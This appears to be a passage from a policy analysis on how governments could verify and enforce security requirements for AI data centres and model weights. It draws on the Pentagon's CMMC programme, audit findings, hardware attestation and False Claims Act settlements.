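Verification means gathering evidence about whether a company does what a mandate requires, and enforcement is what happens to the company if it doesn't. Verification can't make up for a vague standard, such as FERC's rule for substations.

### Five ways to check

| Method | Who or what supplies the evidence | What it can show at an AI data centre | What it can't show |
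|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company, in a signed statement | Facts that mainly the company knows, such as where it keeps copies of the weights | Whether the statement is true |
| Outside assessment | A private firm that visits and tests samples | Whether the required controls worked during the visit | What changed the next day |
| Government inspection | Officials, who may have secret intelligence | The same, and whether the defences suit attacks that few outsiders know about | Anything about sites they have no time to visit |
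| Continuous monitoring | Sensors and logs that report automatically | A jump in outgoing data or a new administrator's account | Theft by a route without sensors, or by someone who can falsify the logs |
| Hardware attestation | The chip, in a signed report | Which firmware and software the chip is running | Who is in the room, or whether another copy of the weights exists |

The methods lower in the table can miss problems that those above might catch. If an engineer took a bribe and carried the weights out on a disk, every chip would still correctly report that it was running approved software, and the network sensors would detect nothing. An assessor who had tested the searches at the door might have found the gap beforehand.

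Self-attestation is the cheapest method, so governments tend to start with it. The best evidence on how well it works comes from the Pentagon.

### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

For years the Defense Department relied on contractors to report their own compliance with the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, as it acknowledged in the rule that later set up CMMC (Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Publishes Final CMMC Program Rule* (2024)).

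The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) tested that approach. Auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out for reasons such as expired contracts or contracts that involved no sensitive information. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine of the others, including weak passwords and unfixed known vulnerabilities. In a separate case, classified information was left unprotected on a commercial cloud for almost two years. The contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

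Crusius (2023), in *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance*, describes a later inspector general report that drew on five fraud investigations. In all five, investigators found the contractors' self-certifications inaccurate.

Neither group of companies represents contractors in general, because the auditors didn't choose the nine at random and the five investigations concerned companies already under suspicion. Still, nine out of nine is a bad result for measures as basic as passwords, and the finding about the contracting offices doesn't depend on the sample.

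### Six years to the first contract clause

In December 2019 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to produce a framework for contractors' cybersecurity by 1 February 2020. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds few security requirements of its own. Its stated purpose is to verify that contractors have implemented the security measures already required of them (Department of Defense, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2024).

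Contractors objected to the complexity and cost of the first version, and in November 2021 the Department announced a simpler one. The Department estimated that an assessment would cost $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The rule establishing the programme followed in October 2024. Contract clauses began to include it on 10 November 2025.

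| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Planned check | Check since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Yearly self-assessment | Unchanged |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
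| 3 | The most critical of that information | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Assessment by a government team every three years | Suspended |

At every level, a company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The Department planned to introduce the checks in phases. The first year relied on self-assessments, even though the scheme existed because self-assessment had failed. Outside assessments were to follow in November 2026, government assessments in November 2027 and full coverage by November 2028.

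### The July suspension

On 13 July 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become mandatory, the Department suspended them and all later phases. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucratic burdens, especially for small businesses (Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the Department's suppliers. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a shortage of assessors.

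Contractors' underlying duties didn't change. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, they must still comply with DFARS 7012, meet the 110 requirements, report incidents within 72 hours, assess themselves and file the resulting scores with the Department. Officials still carry out some assessments themselves.

The Department set up a task force and gave it 60 days to recommend reforms. It also asked contractors for their views, including on how to make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses supported the pause, as might be expected from companies that would have to pay for the assessments (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, argued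 against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessor firms, defended the market it runs but agreed that some of the scheme's cost and paperwork could be cut.

Davies also wants the scheme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. This is the best argument for reform, since a company can pass an assessment and switch off its defences a month later. But a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness, and it is not independent.

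Davies promised to publish the task force's report (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with CMMC's long-standing problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The outside assessments were still suspended in early December.

A survey of contractors published in August suggests that the remaining self-assessments may not be reliable. The average score was the highest yet, but only 65% of contractors were extremely or very confident that their own score was accurate, down from 89% (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Of those that had already undergone an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt, although 97% had paid for help to prepare,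 MeriTalk reported. CyberSheath, which sponsored the survey, sells that kind of help and benefits if contractors worry. Even so, when more than a third of companies fail at first despite professional help, there is little reason to trust the scores of those that had none.

### An AI scheme built on CMMC

Section 1513 directs the Department to build its AI security framework on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. If officials did that now, the framework would rely on self-assessment.

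But the reasons for suspending CMMC mostly don't apply to frontier AI. The Department has about 200,000 suppliers, many of them small workshops for which a $100,000 assessment is a serious expense. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they spend billions of dollars doing it. The fee would be trivial for them, and a government team could visit all of their main sites. The AI framework should borrow from Level 3, where government officials do the assessments, rather than Level 2, which relied on a market that ran short of assessors.

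Much of the rest of CMMC would need to change for AI. It sets a company's required security level by the sensitivity of the government information the company holds, which probably doesn't include the weights of a commercial model. An AI scheme would have to set the level by what the model can do. Assessments every three years are also too infrequent for a site where a developer can load a new model overnight.

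CMMC's treatment of gaps is riskier still. A company can pass Level 2 conditionally with some requirements unmet, as long as it closes the gaps within 180 days (Department of War's *About CMMC*). In that time, a thief with a 10-megabit-per-second connection could copy a two-terabyte model nine times. A conditional pass is fine for missing paperwork, but a site shouldn't receive the weights until it has both two-person control and a limit on outgoing data.

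### Who assesses the assessors

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessor firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead a team. If 60,000 of the Department's suppliers needed an outside assessment every three years, there would be 20,000 assessments a year, or about 69 for each lead assessor, more than one a week. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Department had no plan for a shortage. Officials replied that they could waive assessments, but GAO thought frequent waivers might undermine the scheme. Four months later, officials suspended the requirement for all suppliers.

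The contractor chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, so a firm with a reputation for strictness may lose business. To limit this conflict of interest, CMMC bars anyone who has helped a company prepare for an assessment from assessing that company for three years. But a "certified professional" under the scheme can still advise one contractor and help assess another under supervision.

The checks on the assessor firms have been weak. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) found that the accreditation body had authorised all 11 firms it examined without adequately verifying that each had a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead. The Department had no process of its own for catching such mistakes. These procedural failures don't prove that any firm did bad work. Evidence of poor work comes instead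 from a different group of private auditors, whom Congress brought in to clear a backlog of audits of contractors' costs. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that 11 of the 16 such audits it reviewed broke professional standards, though it had deliberately picked audits that questioned few costs.

The best evidence on how to get auditors to report truthfully comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

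AI compute needs protection against assessors' conflicts of interest more than defence contracting does, because few firms can test whether a site would withstand a state attacker, and AI developers are already their clients. A three-year ban on assessing former clients might leave no qualified assessors. A regulator could instead assign the assessors, pay them from a fee on developers, much as industry fees fund the PCAOB, and repeat a few of their tests. The FRONTIER Act would license verification organisations, but a licence alone doesn't remove their incentive to please clients.

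### Reports signed by chips

Hardware attestation could replace some of this human work. It proceeds in five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and other important software.
3. A verifier, such as a customer or regulator, sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
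4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported remote attestation since the Hopper generation, released in 2022. A verifier can repeat the check every hour on every chip, which no team of assessors could do. A developer can also withhold the key that decrypts its weights until the chips pass, so a machine that fails never receives a usable copy.

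The weak point is physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, which an attacker could use to fake evidence that an Nvidia GPU was protected. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop such attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the cloud company and fears outside hackers, but a regulator needs to check the cloud company itself, whose staff have unlimited physical access to the machines.

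Attestation also has limits even when nobody cheats. Approved firmware may have flaws, and the verifier has to trust the manufacturer that issued the certificates. A chip the operator never registered sends no report, so someone still has to count the chips.

Tamper protection would make physical attacks harder. Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in sealed devices that erase the keys when someone opens the case. An AI rack is much harder to seal because technicians constantly have to replace failed hardware. Seals that only show that a case has been opened are cheaper, but they are useful only if someone inspects them.

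One proposal would write both features into federal purchasing rules. Agencies would then rent AI chips only from cloud companies whose hardware sends signed reports to a verifier that the agency chooses. Attestation would probably spread to other customers, as features built into a chip tend to, but a cloud company could confine seals and cameras to one government hall. The rule would also have to require companies to use attestation, not just to buy chips capable of it. Assessors could then rely on attestation to check firmware and spend their time on staff, doors and backups. Attestation can't replace visits, though, until chips can withstand attacks by someone who has physical possession of them.

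### Lost contracts and false claims

A contractor that breaks a security clause can lose the contract. Agencies can also exclude a company from new awards, usually for up to three years. Both penalties are uncommon. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2024) counted 2,384 reports of misconduct or poor performance in the government's main database over five years, 90% of them for terminated contracts. GAO says the database has gaps. The reports cover failures of every kind across all agencies, so terminations over cybersecurity must be rarer. Agencies are also reluctant to lose a supplier they depend on.

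The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from a supplier and still keep buying from it. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. An insider who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15–30% of the proceeds.

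In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's allegations, including that it had filed a false security score (Mayer Brown (2026)). The company had given itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired later put the true score at −142, but the company left the old one on file for almost a year. The consultant had assessed the company honestly, but nobody was required to report the result to the Pentagon.

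LOGZONE, a small Navy contractor in Alabama, had given itself a perfect score of 110, but a government team that assessed it in 2024 gave it a negative score (National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026)). The company settled in June 2026 for $507,144. That is about three-quarters of the value of the two contracts concerned, which 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors* puts at around $680,000.

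Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026 over one business unit's failure to meet the cybersecurity terms of a defence contract (Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*). Honeywell's aerospace business had sales of about $15 billion in 2024, so the settlement equalled a little more than an hour's revenue.

Such cases are rare. The LOGZONE settlement was the first cybersecurity settlement to become public that fiscal year, almost nine months in (Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026)). Most of the money recovered under the Act comes from health care, which brought in $5.7 billion in 2025 (Fox Rothschild's *DOJ’s 2025 FCA Statistics* (2026)). Fines under the grid standards can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day, but one of the largest so far was $10 million for 127 violations.

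### Can liability do the work alone?

Some companies will comply with a mandate even if nobody verifies compliance, because they are honest or afraid of being sued, though the 2019 audit might suggest that an unverified mandate has no effect. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* argues that the suspension makes the signed self-assessments more important, because each one is a statement to the government for which the company can be held liable.

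Liability also has an advantage over assessors, because employees see what happens every day, including what the company cleans up before a visit. Contractors have become less confident in their own scores, possibly because the threat of lawsuits makes them check more carefully, although the outside assessments they were expecting could equally explain it.

But all nine contractors in the 2019 audit were already liable for false claims, and all nine had deficiencies. Prosecutors weren't yet pursuing such cases systematically. The Justice Department's initiative on cybersecurity fraud began only in 2021, so the audit shows what liability does when companies have little reason to expect a lawsuit. If a company cares only about money, it will comply when

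*yearly cost of complying < yearly chance of being caught × penalty*

Suppose that proper security costs an AI developer $100 million a year.

| Penalty if caught | Chance of being caught needed for the developer to comply |
|---|---|
| $2 million, about what Honeywell paid | Even certainty isn't enough |
| $365 million, a year of fines at the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day | 27% a year |
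| $600 million, three times a defence agreement the size of OpenAI's | 17% a year |

The last row assumes a court would count the whole agreement as the government's loss, which is a high estimate. The False Claims Act doesn't apply to a developer that sells only to private customers.

A government assessment exposed LOGZONE's false score, and a whistleblower exposed MORSECORP's, so in both cases liability depended on someone who had seen the evidence. Weak security at an AI developer could stay hidden even after its weights were stolen.

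Random inspections could raise the chance of being caught enough to deter breaches, at a modest cost. If officials inspect one developer in five each year and miss one serious breach in ten, the yearly chance of being caught is 18%, which is just enough to deter a breach if the penalty is $600 million. With the FRONTIER Act's fines, officials would have to inspect about one developer in three each year.
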